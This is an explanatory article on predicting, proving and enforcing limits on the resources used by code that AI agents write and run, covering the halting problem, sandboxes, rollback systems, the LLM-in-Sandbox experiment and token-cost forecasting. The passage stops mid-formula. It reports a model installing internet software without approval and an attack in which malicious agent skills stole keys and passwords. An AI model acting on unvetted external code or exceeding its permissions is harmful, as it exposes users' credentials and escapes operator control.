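# Bounding and predicting the resource use of code that AI systems write and run

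## Why the cost of running code cannot always be known in advance

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Many agents now act by writing programs in the middle of a task, and the surrounding software runs each program at once, often before any person has read it. These programs use processor time, memory and disk space, and the amount is often unclear until they have run. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. People who run agents therefore estimate a program's resource use, prove an upper limit on it, or stop the program when it reaches a set limit.

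### One task and its two costs

Suppose a user gives an agent a file of 200,000 customer records and asks which ones describe the same person. The model writes a short Python script that compares every record with every other. This requires about 20 billion comparisons, which would take five and a half hours at a million per second, so the software running the script stops it after 90 seconds and returns an error. The model then writes a script that groups the records by postcode and compares only those that share one. With 2,000 postcodes of 100 records each, about 10 million comparisons remain, and the script finishes in about ten seconds.

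*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. It turns the text into tokens, the units (usually a word or part of one) in which providers count and bill a model's input and output. The model then produces either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request that the software run a command. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Nothing in the loop fixes the number of rounds in advance, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

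A model's context is the text it receives in one call, and every round adds to it. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, ten calls send a total of 55,000 tokens and a hundred calls send about 5 million, because each call sends the whole history again. Providers reduce the computation this requires by reusing earlier work for the part of the prompt that has not changed. Bolin explains that when this works, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. Every model also has a maximum context, but this limits a single call rather than the whole task. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues.

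These model calls, together with the retries and tests, make up the writing process. The resources this process uses are separate from those needed to run the code, and are a poor guide to them. The first script in the example might take a few hundred tokens to write and would then occupy a processor for hours. An agent can also use a million tokens debugging a script that runs in a millisecond.

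Agents usually run their code in a sandbox, a restricted environment where code can reach only the files, network and resources that its operator allows. A common kind is the container, which is isolated but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation of a service that runs code written by the company's Claude models, describes a container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and no internet access. In the mode where Claude's scripts can call tools, each block of Python code is also limited to 90 seconds of elapsed time. The latest version of the tool runs code the same way as the previous one, but its description includes the 90-second limit so that the model can plan long computations around it.

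Codex's shell tool has an optional field in which the model can set a timeout for its own command. The Codex sandbox covers only this tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

### Prediction, proof and enforcement

A prediction is an estimate, made before or during a run, of the resources the run will use. An engineer might predict the first script's running time by trying it on 1,000 records, which takes half a second, and scaling up. If she assumes that the time grows in proportion to the file, she predicts 100 seconds for the full 200,000 records. The full run actually takes 200 times as long as she predicted, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. A better understanding of the script gives a better estimate, and a rough estimate is often enough to choose between two scripts, but an estimate doesn't guarantee what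 a particular run will use.

A proved bound is a limit that analysis of the program shows the cost will never exceed, provided stated assumptions hold. The first script makes exactly *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons on *n* records. If the file has at most 200,000 records and no comparison takes longer than two microseconds, the comparisons take at most about eleven hours. The guarantee no longer holds if an assumption fails, for example because one address field holds ten megabytes of text. A correct bound can also be too high to be useful. The second script normally finishes in ten seconds, but without a further assumption about postcodes it has the same eleven-hour bound as the first, because all 200,000 customers could share one postcode.

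An enforced limit is a ceiling at which the surrounding system slows, refuses or stops the code, regardless of what anyone predicted. Operating systems, for example, can cap the memory and processor share of a group of processes. Enforcing a limit requires no understanding of the program, so it is the natural choice for code that nobody has read. But a limit does not guarantee a useful result. In the example, 90 seconds of computing produced an error message and no list of duplicates. A limit also covers only the resource it counts, so a script limited to 90 seconds can still make many paid requests if it has a network connection.

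### The halting problem

Any estimate of a program's running time assumes that the program finishes. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, proved that no general method can answer questions of this kind. His machines were meant to print digits forever, and he showed, among other things, that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, made the same point about ordinary programs that stop or get stuck in a loop. The version below gives each program an input, which avoids the question of how a program obtains its own text.

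1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input *x*. H always finishes. It outputs "yes" if P would finish on *x* and "no" if P would run for ever.
2. Use H to build another program, G. Given the text of a program P, G runs H to find out whether P finishes when its input is P's own text. If H outputs "yes", G enters an endless loop. If H outputs "no", G stops.
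3. Now run G on the text of G. If H outputs "yes" for this case, G loops for ever and H was wrong. If H outputs "no", G stops and H was wrong again.
4. The argument used nothing about H except that it always finishes with a correct answer. So no such H exists.

The argument starts with one checker and constructs a program, G, that this checker fails on. A different checker may handle G correctly, but the same construction produces another program that it fails on.

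Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that if a property concerns only what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether that program has the property. Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the formal version in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. A set of inputs is recursively enumerable if some program accepts exactly the inputs in it. If A is a collection of some but not all recursively enumerable sets, then no procedure can decide, for every program M, whether the set that M accepts belongs to A.

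A perfect checker for almost any property of a program's behavior could also be used to decide whether programs halt. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program correctly sorts lists. To find out whether a program P finishes on input *x*, one could write a second program that runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list by a method known to be correct. This second program sorts lists correctly if and only if P finishes on *x*, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

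Rice's theorem concerns the results of programs, and two programs with identical results can differ enormously in the time they take. The theorem therefore does not rule out knowing a program's cost, though people sometimes cite it as though it did. Hemaspaandra and Rothe stress this distinction in a footnote, using the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. That question is about the machine's actions, and it is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer.

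There is also no procedure that can always tell whether a program's running time on *all* inputs stays within some fixed multiple of *n*², where *n* is the length of the input. To see why, take a program P with no input and build a program Q that, given an input of *n* characters, runs P for *n* steps. If P has not finished by then, Q stops; if P has finished, Q runs for another *n*³ steps. When P never finishes, Q's running time stays within a fixed multiple of *n*². When P finishes after 500 steps, for example, Q takes more than *n*³ steps on every input longer than 500 characters. A procedure that could always tell these cases apart would therefore reveal whether P halts, which no procedure can do for every program.

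### Where correct answers remain possible

None of this prevents a correct answer about a particular program. Turing noted in a footnote that one can often show that whole classes of machines print digits forever, even though no general process can decide this for every machine. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which does not rule out a decision in a particular case. For example, we can tell that the record-matching script finishes, because both of its loops run over a finite file.

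It can still be very hard to tell whether a particular program halts. A few lines of code can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's last theorem and stop if the search finds any. Whether that program halts was an open question for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s and so showed that the program never halts.

Another solution is to restrict the language. If the number of repetitions of every loop must be fixed before it begins, and no function may call itself, then every program finishes, provided that its basic operations do. Bounds also become easy to compute. For example, three nested loops of at most 1,000 repetitions each run their innermost instruction at most a billion times. Programmers of real-time systems, where a routine has to finish before a deadline, work in restricted styles for this reason. However, such a language is less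 expressive. It does not allow a loop that repeats "until the answer is accurate enough" unless the programmer also sets a maximum number of repetitions.

A tool for an unrestricted language can be reliable if it may return "unknown" as well as "finishes" and "runs for ever". The halting argument no longer rules this out, because "unknown" is never a wrong answer about G. The termination prover T2 works this way, and it has proved automatically that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return. An analyser's value depends on how often it gives a definite answer about the code that people or agents actually write, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would never be wrong either. Language models can also predict whether a program will terminate, and researchers have measured how often they are right, but these predictions are not proofs.

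### What a limit on memory or time changes

Turing's result assumes a machine that can always obtain more memory, which no real computer can do. A machine with *m* bits of memory, counting everything that can affect its next step, including disk and processor registers, has at most 2^*m* different states. If the machine is deterministic and receives no outside input, its present state fixes the next one, so within 2^*m* steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. The halting problem for this machine is therefore decidable, because a checker can run it for 2^*m* steps, and if it has not halted by then, it never will. The checker needs more memory than the machine it checks, since the step counter alone takes up about *m* bits. The halting argument does not rule out such a checker, because a program G that contained it would not fit into the machine.

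Detecting endless loops by waiting for a program to repeat a state is impractical because even a small memory has too many possible states. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which gives 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. The 5 GiB of memory in Anthropic's container is about 43 billion bits, and the number of states has about 13 billion digits. Some endless loops can be detected early because they return to the same state after a few steps. But a loop that only adds one to a 64-bit counter does not repeat a state for 2^64 rounds, which would take more than 580 years at a billion rounds a second.

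A time limit helps more, because it is always possible to decide whether a program halts within *T* steps by running it for that many steps. An operator who enforces a time limit does this. But the answer comes only after the run has used the computing resources, so a method that gives it sooner would be better.

No method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes within *T* steps much faster than by running it for *T* steps. Suppose the limit *T* depends on the length *n* of the input, for instance *T* = *n*³, and a checker C could always determine whether a program finishes within the limit in far fewer than *T* steps. One could then build a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs C to check whether P finishes within the limit when given its own text. If C outputs "yes", D keeps running until the limit has passed, and if C outputs "no", D stops at once. When D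 is given its own text, C is therefore wrong in both cases. The argument requires C to be fast because D must stop within the limit after a "no". If C needed *T* steps or more, D would exceed the limit while C was still running, so "no" would be correct and there would be no contradiction. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, makes the argument exact. A sharper version from 1966 leaves only a logarithmic factor between the time known to be enough and the time known to be too little.

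Again, the theorem only rules out a tool that can find a shortcut for any code an agent might produce. Particular programs can still have one. For the record-matching script, multiplying 200,000 by 199,999 and halving the result gives the number of comparisons without making any of them.

### The price of stopping a program

When prediction is uncertain and proof is unavailable, the system must therefore enforce limits while the code runs, which has its own drawbacks. A script stopped after 90 seconds loses any unsaved data it held in memory. The operator does not learn whether it would have finished a second later or never. If the agent reruns the same script, it repeats the same 90 seconds of computation.

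Worse, the program may have changed something before it stopped. In a container without network access, the damage is at most a half-written file, but it is greater when the code acts on the outside world. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car for a holiday, then sends a confirmation email. If a step fails on the way, the flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the email. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state resets the agent's memory but leaves the bookings in place. If a failure occurs after a tool has acted but before it has reported back, the agent sees an error, tries again, and may book the same room twice.

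Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, groups such steps into a transaction. It carries out reversible actions at once, keeping a way to undo each, and holds back irreversible ones, such as the email, until the whole group can go through. In one test, each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of failing while an agent worked through 30 retail customer-service tasks. With Atomix, 17 tasks ended correctly and left no stray effects. Most of the alternatives achieved this in between none and 7 per cent of tasks, but one, which replays the agent's steps from a checkpoint, managed 16 tasks, which was not statistically distinguishable from Atomix's result. Atomix had a clearer advantage with irreversible actions. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. These results depend on someone having correctly labelled each tool's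 actions as reversible or not, and the failure rate was chosen to stress the system, not to estimate how often real tools fail.

Undoing staged work can be fast. *Cordon* (2026), which describes another transaction system for agents, reports a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials with scripted actions and no model calls. But few systems support rollback, the reversal of earlier changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. These include systems that can only correct their own stored records. Even fewer works address reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion.

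## Whether a general AI system will write its own code: the LLM-in-Sandbox experiment

An operator could avoid many of these problems by refusing to run any code that an agent has just written and limiting the agent to programs that people wrote and tested in advance. Whether this is realistic depends on how much worse a general AI system, meant to handle problems its designers did not foresee, performs when it cannot write new programs.

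### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that solves problems by generating programs and running them. It works on any problem, such as factoring a large number, whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. A program that is *l* bits long gets a fraction 2^−*l* of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share. The search stops when a program outputs a solution that passes the check.

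If one of these programs solves the problem, and running it and checking its answer takes *t* steps, the whole search takes at most about 2^*l* × *t* steps. For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets 1/1,024 of the time, so it finishes after about a million steps. The search may end sooner if another program finds a solution first.

A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so a practical version works in rounds. In round *i* it runs every program shorter than *i* bits for 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, where *l* is the program's length in bits. If none succeeds, it starts again with twice the time. The 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps in round 20, which is enough for it to finish. If no program is the beginning of another, the programs' shares of each round's 2^*i* steps add up to at most one, so the twenty rounds together take no more than about two million steps.

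The search works despite the halting problem because it limits each program in each round, so an endless loop uses up only its own share. The bound on the total is proved, but nobody can calculate it beforehand because it depends on the length and speed of a program that the search has not yet found. If the problem has no solution, the search never ends.

The real obstacle is the factor 2^*l*. A program of 25 characters, at 8 bits each, is 200 bits long, and 2^200 has 61 digits. Another method, by Hutter, also searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. It takes only about five times as long as the best program with such a proof, plus some additional time. But part of that additional time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls the resulting constants "tremendous".

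Experience can reduce the factor. Ray Solomonoff, another founder of this theory, observed that a system that has solved related problems can reuse parts of the old solutions, so it needs fewer bits to specify a new program. If experience supplies six of the ten bits in the example, the factor falls from 1,024 to 16 and the search takes about 16,000 steps. Achille and Soatto (2025) build on this observation in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* and prove that each bit of information that the training data share with the solution can at best halve the search time. This suggests why a language model trained on a lot of code can often write a working program in a few attempts.

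None of this shows that a general system has to write code. Levin's method shows that generating programs is enough if solutions can be checked quickly and there is a great deal of time. Many tasks have no quick check, and Hutter gives reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, as one problem that the method does not fit. Achille and Soatto also extend the theory to language models that reason in text without running a program. In their example, a model finds the largest solution of *x*³ + 5*x*² − 74*x* + 120 = 0 by trying small whole numbers until 2 works, then factorising the remaining quadratic to get 5. A few lines of Python would give the same answer, so the choice between text and code depends on which uses fewer resources and is more reliable for the task.

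### Seven models with and without a computer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, measured what language models gain from access to a general-purpose computer. Their system, LLM-in-Sandbox, gives a model a Linux container with Python, common scientific libraries and internet access. The model has one tool for running any command, one for viewing and editing files, and one for ending the task. Each run is limited to 100 turns and, for most tasks, about 65,000 tokens in total. If a command runs for more than ten seconds, the model can wait or interrupt it. The researchers compared models using this system with the same models answering directly in text.

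The LLM-in-Sandbox experiment tested seven models from 2025 in six domains outside programming. The tests were 30 competition mathematics problems (16 attempts at each), 650 physics problems, 450 chemistry questions, 500 medical questions, 100 questions about long documents (four attempts at each), and 300 writing tasks with precise constraints. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed when the model had the sandbox.

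| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
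| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Thirty-four of the 42 scores rose. GPT-5's score rose from 87.8 to 97.9 per cent in mathematics but fell from 55.8 to 49.0 in biomedicine. The smallest model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, did worse in four domains, including mathematics, where its score fell from 46.0 to 32.5. Cheng and colleagues describe the stronger models' gains as consistent, although four of the 36 scores for the six larger models fell. Some of the gains are also tiny, such as GPT-5's half a point in chemistry, which amounts to about two questions out of 450.

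The researchers also measured token use for four of the models. On average the sandbox reduced it by 16 to 51 per cent, but the whole saving came from the tasks with long documents, which the model could search on disk instead of receiving them in its context. In the other five domains taken together, all four models used more tokens with the sandbox, with increases ranging from about 17 per cent for MiniMax-M2 to nearly sixfold for Qwen3-Coder. Running the commands and scripts on these tasks took less than 4 per cent of the total time, far less than writing them. A container needed about 200 megabytes of memory at its peak.

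### What the models did with the computer

In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of some compounds from their names. It first installed RDKit, a chemistry library for Python, but the library would not load because it conflicted with the installed version of another package. By the eighth turn the model was installing Java. It then looked up OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures, installed it, and ran it on the eighteenth turn. The researchers had provided neither Java nor OPSIN, and someone listing tools for six subjects could easily have left them out. The model wrote the commands that found, installed and ran this software, but other people had written the program that did the chemistry.

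In another run, the model did something closer to Levin's search. The task was to write three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. The sentences in its first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them shared the word "the". The model then wrote a program that combined sentence templates and tested each combination. The program found 363 combinations that met both conditions. Because the check was quick and exact, the program could try far more candidates than the model could have written out itself.

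Cheng and colleagues also searched the models' commands and scripts for typical patterns to count how often the models used the computer in different ways. In mathematics, 43.4 per cent of turns included computation, which the researchers defined as numerical solvers, long loops, simulations and the like. Chemistry had the highest use of outside resources, such as downloaded packages, at 18.4 per cent of turns. Across all domains, the six larger models computed in 12.5 per cent of turns and worked with files in 21.1 per cent. If the 12.5 per cent average gives the six domains equal weight, only about 6 per cent of turns outside mathematics included computation. The definition excludes simple code, such as a script that adds ten numbers, so the models ran code more often than these figures suggest.

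The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 took almost twice as many turns as the other models, 23.7 against 12.6, and used only 2.9 per cent of them for computation. The researchers then trained it in the sandbox on general reading tasks, rewarding correct answers. Training cut its turns to 7.0 and raised its mathematics score with the sandbox from 32.5, which was below its plain-text score of 46.0, to 53.3. Its earlier losses with the sandbox therefore seem to come from a lack of skill with the computer, which training could largely correct.

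### Whether the gains came from code

Under the published system prompt, the model "MUST write code to a file and execute it" and may not write an answer directly into the script. The researchers adjusted the wording slightly for each domain. An experiment with this prompt cannot show that models write programs when they are free not to, although Cheng and colleagues say that the models' use of the computer emerged naturally. The models did show some initiative in how they followed the instructions, since the prompt doesn't mention Java or OPSIN.

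The ban on direct answers may even have lowered some scores. Many medical questions mainly test knowledge and require little calculation, so a model that already knows the answer gains nothing by writing a program to output it. That could explain part of GPT-5's loss in biomedicine. The researchers suggest instead that models did not make full use of the computer in this domain, where their runs were shortest, averaging 6.5 turns. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

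The sandbox also changed several things at once. It gave a model files, internet access and many turns to see the results of its work, whereas a model without it gave a single response. The researchers reworded the problems so that models could not look up the answers, and they checked a sample of runs by hand. But they did not test a model that had many turns and a good set of fixed tools, such as an equation solver, a document search and a converter for chemical names. If that model had scored as well as the one in the sandbox, the gains would have come from the tools and feedback, and writing new code would have added little.

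Most of the mathematics problems did not require code. Kimi-K2 scored 90.2 per cent on them in plain text, without a computer, and GPT-5 scored 87.8. Training in the sandbox also raised the small Qwen3 model's plain-text mathematics score from 46.0 to 51.0, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to habits of organising and checking work that the model picked up there. Even so, the six larger models gained 4 to 15 points with the sandbox, enough that many operators will want to use it. Code has an obvious advantage when a task involves exact arithmetic, a search through many candidates or a document too long to fit in the context.

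### Developing software separately from using it

A system could have these advantages without running each program as soon as the model has written it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that general capability could come from many specialised services, including one that develops new services. An online translation system, for instance, doesn't need to contain the machinery for building translation systems. Its developers can use far more data, computation and time to build it than a single translation would justify. The finished system then stays the same long enough for people to test it before they rely on it, and in Drexler's proposal the systems that build it are stable too.

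He was mainly discussing the development of AI systems, but the same design could apply to an agent's scripts. One system would write a program, a separate process would test it and set its limits, and the agent doing the task could call only approved programs.

Drexler also considers tasks that nobody foresaw. He pictures services as tiles covering the surface of all possible tasks, where a gap is a task that no existing service can perform. A development service fills the gap on demand, but the task takes more time and resources the first time. If the development service fails, a broader and still slower research service takes over. An AI system therefore still writes new code for new problems, but somebody or something checks the code before the agent uses it.

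This design is slower on the first use. Suppose an agent can write a throwaway script in two minutes, while developing and approving a reusable program takes an hour. The reusable program saves time only after thirty uses, and a task like the chemistry problem may never come up again. Testing is also harder when a problem is new, because someone has to decide what a correct result is. The testers have to run the program before anyone has approved it, so they need a sandbox and enforced limits too.

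Drexler presented his model partly as a description of how people were already developing AI. Coding agents such as Codex fit that description less well because they write and run programs within a single loop. Development and use remain separate in one important way, since the model's parameters do not change while it writes scripts, and companies still train and test models before releasing them. Drexler wrote that his approach would mitigate the problem of controlling general agents without solving it, and that connected services might together develop risky behavior that nobody intended.

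### Offering only fixed tools

A stricter design gives the agent a fixed list of tools that it cannot add to. The operator can test each tool in advance and set its limits and permissions. When an unforeseen problem arises, the agent can combine the tools in a new order, reason in text, or give up. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Tools* that a fixed list is inadequate for science, because useful scientific functions are scattered and come in no standard form, and nobody can list in advance the ones that new research will need. In the chemistry run, a fixed list that included OPSIN would have saved the model most of its eighteen turns. Without OPSIN on the list, the model would have had to work out the structures itself, with a greater risk of error.

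A fixed list of tools restricts an agent only if none of the tools accepts a program as input. LLM-in-Sandbox had a fixed list of three tools, but one could run any command, so the list barely restricted what the model could do. Even when the tools are harmless and use few resources, the operator still needs a cap on the number of calls, like the experiment's limit of 100 turns.

With generated code, the first real run of a new script is often also its first test, and the operator has no record of earlier runs from which to predict its resource use. In some systems the script can also call the model again, which makes its resource use even harder to predict. But the agent can immediately attempt a problem that would otherwise have to wait for a developer.

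### Agents that keep the tools they make

Some agents combine these approaches by writing a tool when they need one and keeping it for later. The system that Lu and colleagues built divides a scientific problem into steps and searches its library for a function whose description resembles each step. If nothing is similar enough, the model writes a new Python function. The system checks the syntax, runs the function and tests whether it makes sense for the subject. It then splits the function into smaller parts and keeps those that do not closely resemble an existing tool. When the library exceeds a set size (500 functions in the main tests), the system removes functions it has rarely used.

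The system started with an empty library and produced 925 functions, more than half of them for physics. Lu and colleagues contrast it with earlier systems, such as LATM and ToolMaker, that make their tools in a separate phase, much as Drexler proposed. They object that such systems cannot adapt while solving a problem.

Their own system was more accurate than the five methods they compared it with, but the main results use GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model might need less help from a library, or might write better tools for it. Another limitation is that the system kept a function in its library of 925 only if it had helped to reach an answer already known to be correct, and an agent working on a new problem has no such answer to check against.

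Mistakes matter more when an agent keeps its tools, because a faulty function in a library can spoil every later task that uses it rather than a single result. *SoK*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), is a survey of reusable "skills" for agents. A skill is a stored procedure, which may consist of code or written instructions, with conditions for when to use it and when to stop. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built up an early collection of skills by saving code that had worked. Jiang and colleagues discuss results from SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark on which skills that people had selected and checked raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents had generated lowered them by 1.3 points. They attribute the loss to rules that were wrong or too specific.

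That result favours Drexler's separation, though the curated skills may have done better partly because they had better authors, and not only because somebody had checked them. Software from a separate supplier is also not safe by default. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace for agents and stole access keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The model in the chemistry run took a similar risk, although inside a container, when it chose and installed packages from the internet without anyone's approval.

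## Forecasting the cost of the writing process: token use in coding agents

The models in the LLM-in-Sandbox experiment spent far more time writing code than running it. Operators pay for the writing process by the token. They usually learn the price of a task only when it ends, and they pay even if the agent fails.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much coding agents' token use varies and whether the agents can predict it. They tested eight models from 2025 on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which are real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that check the fix. Each model ran in OpenHands, a program that supplies the agent's loop and tools, and attempted every problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many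 as a single question about what a piece of code does.

### How much the cost varies

Some problems need far more tokens than others. Of the 500 problems, the one that used the most tokens used about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Token use also varies when the same model attempts the same problem again. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each problem, and the run that used the most tokens used, on average, about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. In the most extreme case, it used 30 times as many.

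The average ratio matters more to an operator who runs hundreds of tasks, because cheap runs partly offset expensive ones. Someone who has to keep one particular task within a budget needs to worry about the largest ratio. The observed maximum of 30 comes from only four attempts per problem, and more attempts could have raised it but not lowered it. Costs also varied most between runs on the problems with the highest average cost, so forecasts are least reliable for the problems where errors are most expensive.

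Token use also depends on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. All the models had the same problems, so differences in difficulty do not explain the gap, and the models ranked in much the same order on the 230 problems that all eight solved. On the 100 problems that none of them solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million tokens more than on the solved ones, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep searching and retrying because they cannot reliably detect when they are unable to solve a problem.

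### Why input tokens dominate

Most of the tokens in these runs were input, since each call sends the whole history again. Bai and colleagues describe the resulting growth as exponential, although the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

Providers charge much less for cached input, which is input they have recently processed and can reuse. At the GPT-5 prices in the study, a million output tokens cost $10, a million new input tokens $1.25 and a million cached input tokens $0.125, so one output token costs as much as 80 cached ones. The agents used so much cached input that it still cost more than the output. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases, from setup to the final summary, and cached input was the largest part of the cost in all five.

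They also followed one run of 31 rounds. The cost of rereading the history rose slowly and steadily, with sudden increases when something new entered the context, such as a file, test results or a script the agent had just written. The steady part is easy to calculate given the context length and the number of remaining calls. But a forecaster has to guess how many calls the agent will make and how much new text each will add, and both depend on what the agent finds.

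### Whether expensive runs do better

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each problem from cheapest to most expensive. The second-cheapest runs succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but beyond that, accuracy stopped rising with cost. When the researchers ranked the runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell in the runs that used the most.

The runs with high token use contained many more repeated actions, in which the agent opened or edited a file it had already opened or edited. In the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats. Each repeat adds text to the context, so all later calls use more tokens, but it doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to a repair.

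This suggests that letting a run continue for a long time is a poor way to improve accuracy, but it does not show that extra tokens cause failure. An agent that misunderstands a fault early on will probably both use more tokens and fail more often, and a lower token limit would not correct the misunderstanding. Some runs with high token use did succeed, so stopping every run at the second-lowest token count could lose some successes.

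### Human ratings of difficulty

An operator might instead ask an experienced developer how hard a task looks. For SWE-bench Verified, experts rated each problem by how long they thought a professional would need to solve it. Bai and colleagues compared the agents' token use across three groups of problems (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour).

They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of problem pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no tendency either way. Tau was 0.32, which means that, leaving ties aside, the rankings agreed on the order of 66 per cent of pairs and disagreed on 34 per cent.

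The ratings therefore contain some information, but too little to predict how many tokens a single task will use. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11.1 per cent of the problems in the hardest group used fewer tokens than the average one in the easiest. A person who knows where to look may quickly find a fault that an agent has to read twenty files to locate.

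### Asking the agent for an estimate

The agent may estimate its token use more accurately, since it can inspect the code with the same tools it would use for the repair. To test this, Bai and colleagues told each agent to explore the project, optionally run existing tests, and then predict its input and output tokens for each stage of the work without attempting a repair. The prompt included one worked example. Each model made three predictions for each of the 500 problems.

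The researchers then calculated the correlation between predicted and actual tokens, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens. A linear fit to these predictions explains only about 15 per cent of the variation in actual use. For input tokens, which make up most of the cost, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi-K2, and most models predicted input less well than output.

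All eight models also predicted too few tokens. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would not fix this, because the predictions for input tokens stayed within a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions. A factor that corrected the estimates for tasks that used few tokens would leave the estimates for the largest tasks far too low. The worked example in the prompt did not cause the underestimates. When the researchers removed it, most models no longer followed the instructions, and the two that still did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated even more.

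Predicting a task's token use also takes tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task itself. GPT-5.2 used less than 6 per cent as many on the prediction as on the task, and its predictions still correlated moderately with actual use. Predictions improved with each new version of Claude Sonnet, so models released since may do better. For the models in the study, estimates could help flag tasks likely to use many tokens, but they were too inaccurate for quoting a price.

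### How TokenCast describes a run

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns from records of completed runs instead of asking a language model for an estimate. The system revises its forecast as a new run proceeds.

TokenCast divides a run into segments, each made up of one or more consecutive calls, and describes a segment by three numbers:

- *n*, the number of calls in the segment;
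- *g*, the number of tokens by which the context grows between the start of the segment and its end;
- *b*, the tokens left over after subtracting *n* times the length of the context at the start.

For a single call, *b* is just the model's output. For a longer segment, it also includes the tokens the model rereads from earlier in that segment.

Suppose an agent starts a segment with 20,000 tokens in its context and uses 88,000 tokens over four calls. Reading the original context four times accounts for 80,000 of these, so *b* is the remaining 8,000. During the calls the agent opens a file and runs a test, and its context ends up 5,000 tokens longer, so *g* is 5,000.

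The agent then makes ten more calls, with a *b* of 30,000. If the context had stayed at 20,000 tokens, these calls would have used 230,000. They start from 25,000 instead, so they use 280,000. The extra 50,000 tokens come from reading the 5,000 new tokens ten times.

When a second segment follows a first, TokenCast combines them by a rule that includes this cost:

(*n*₁, *g*₁, *b*₁) and (*n*₂, *g*₂, *b*₂) become (*n*₁ + *n*₂, *g*₁ + *g*₂, *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *n*₂ × *g*₁)

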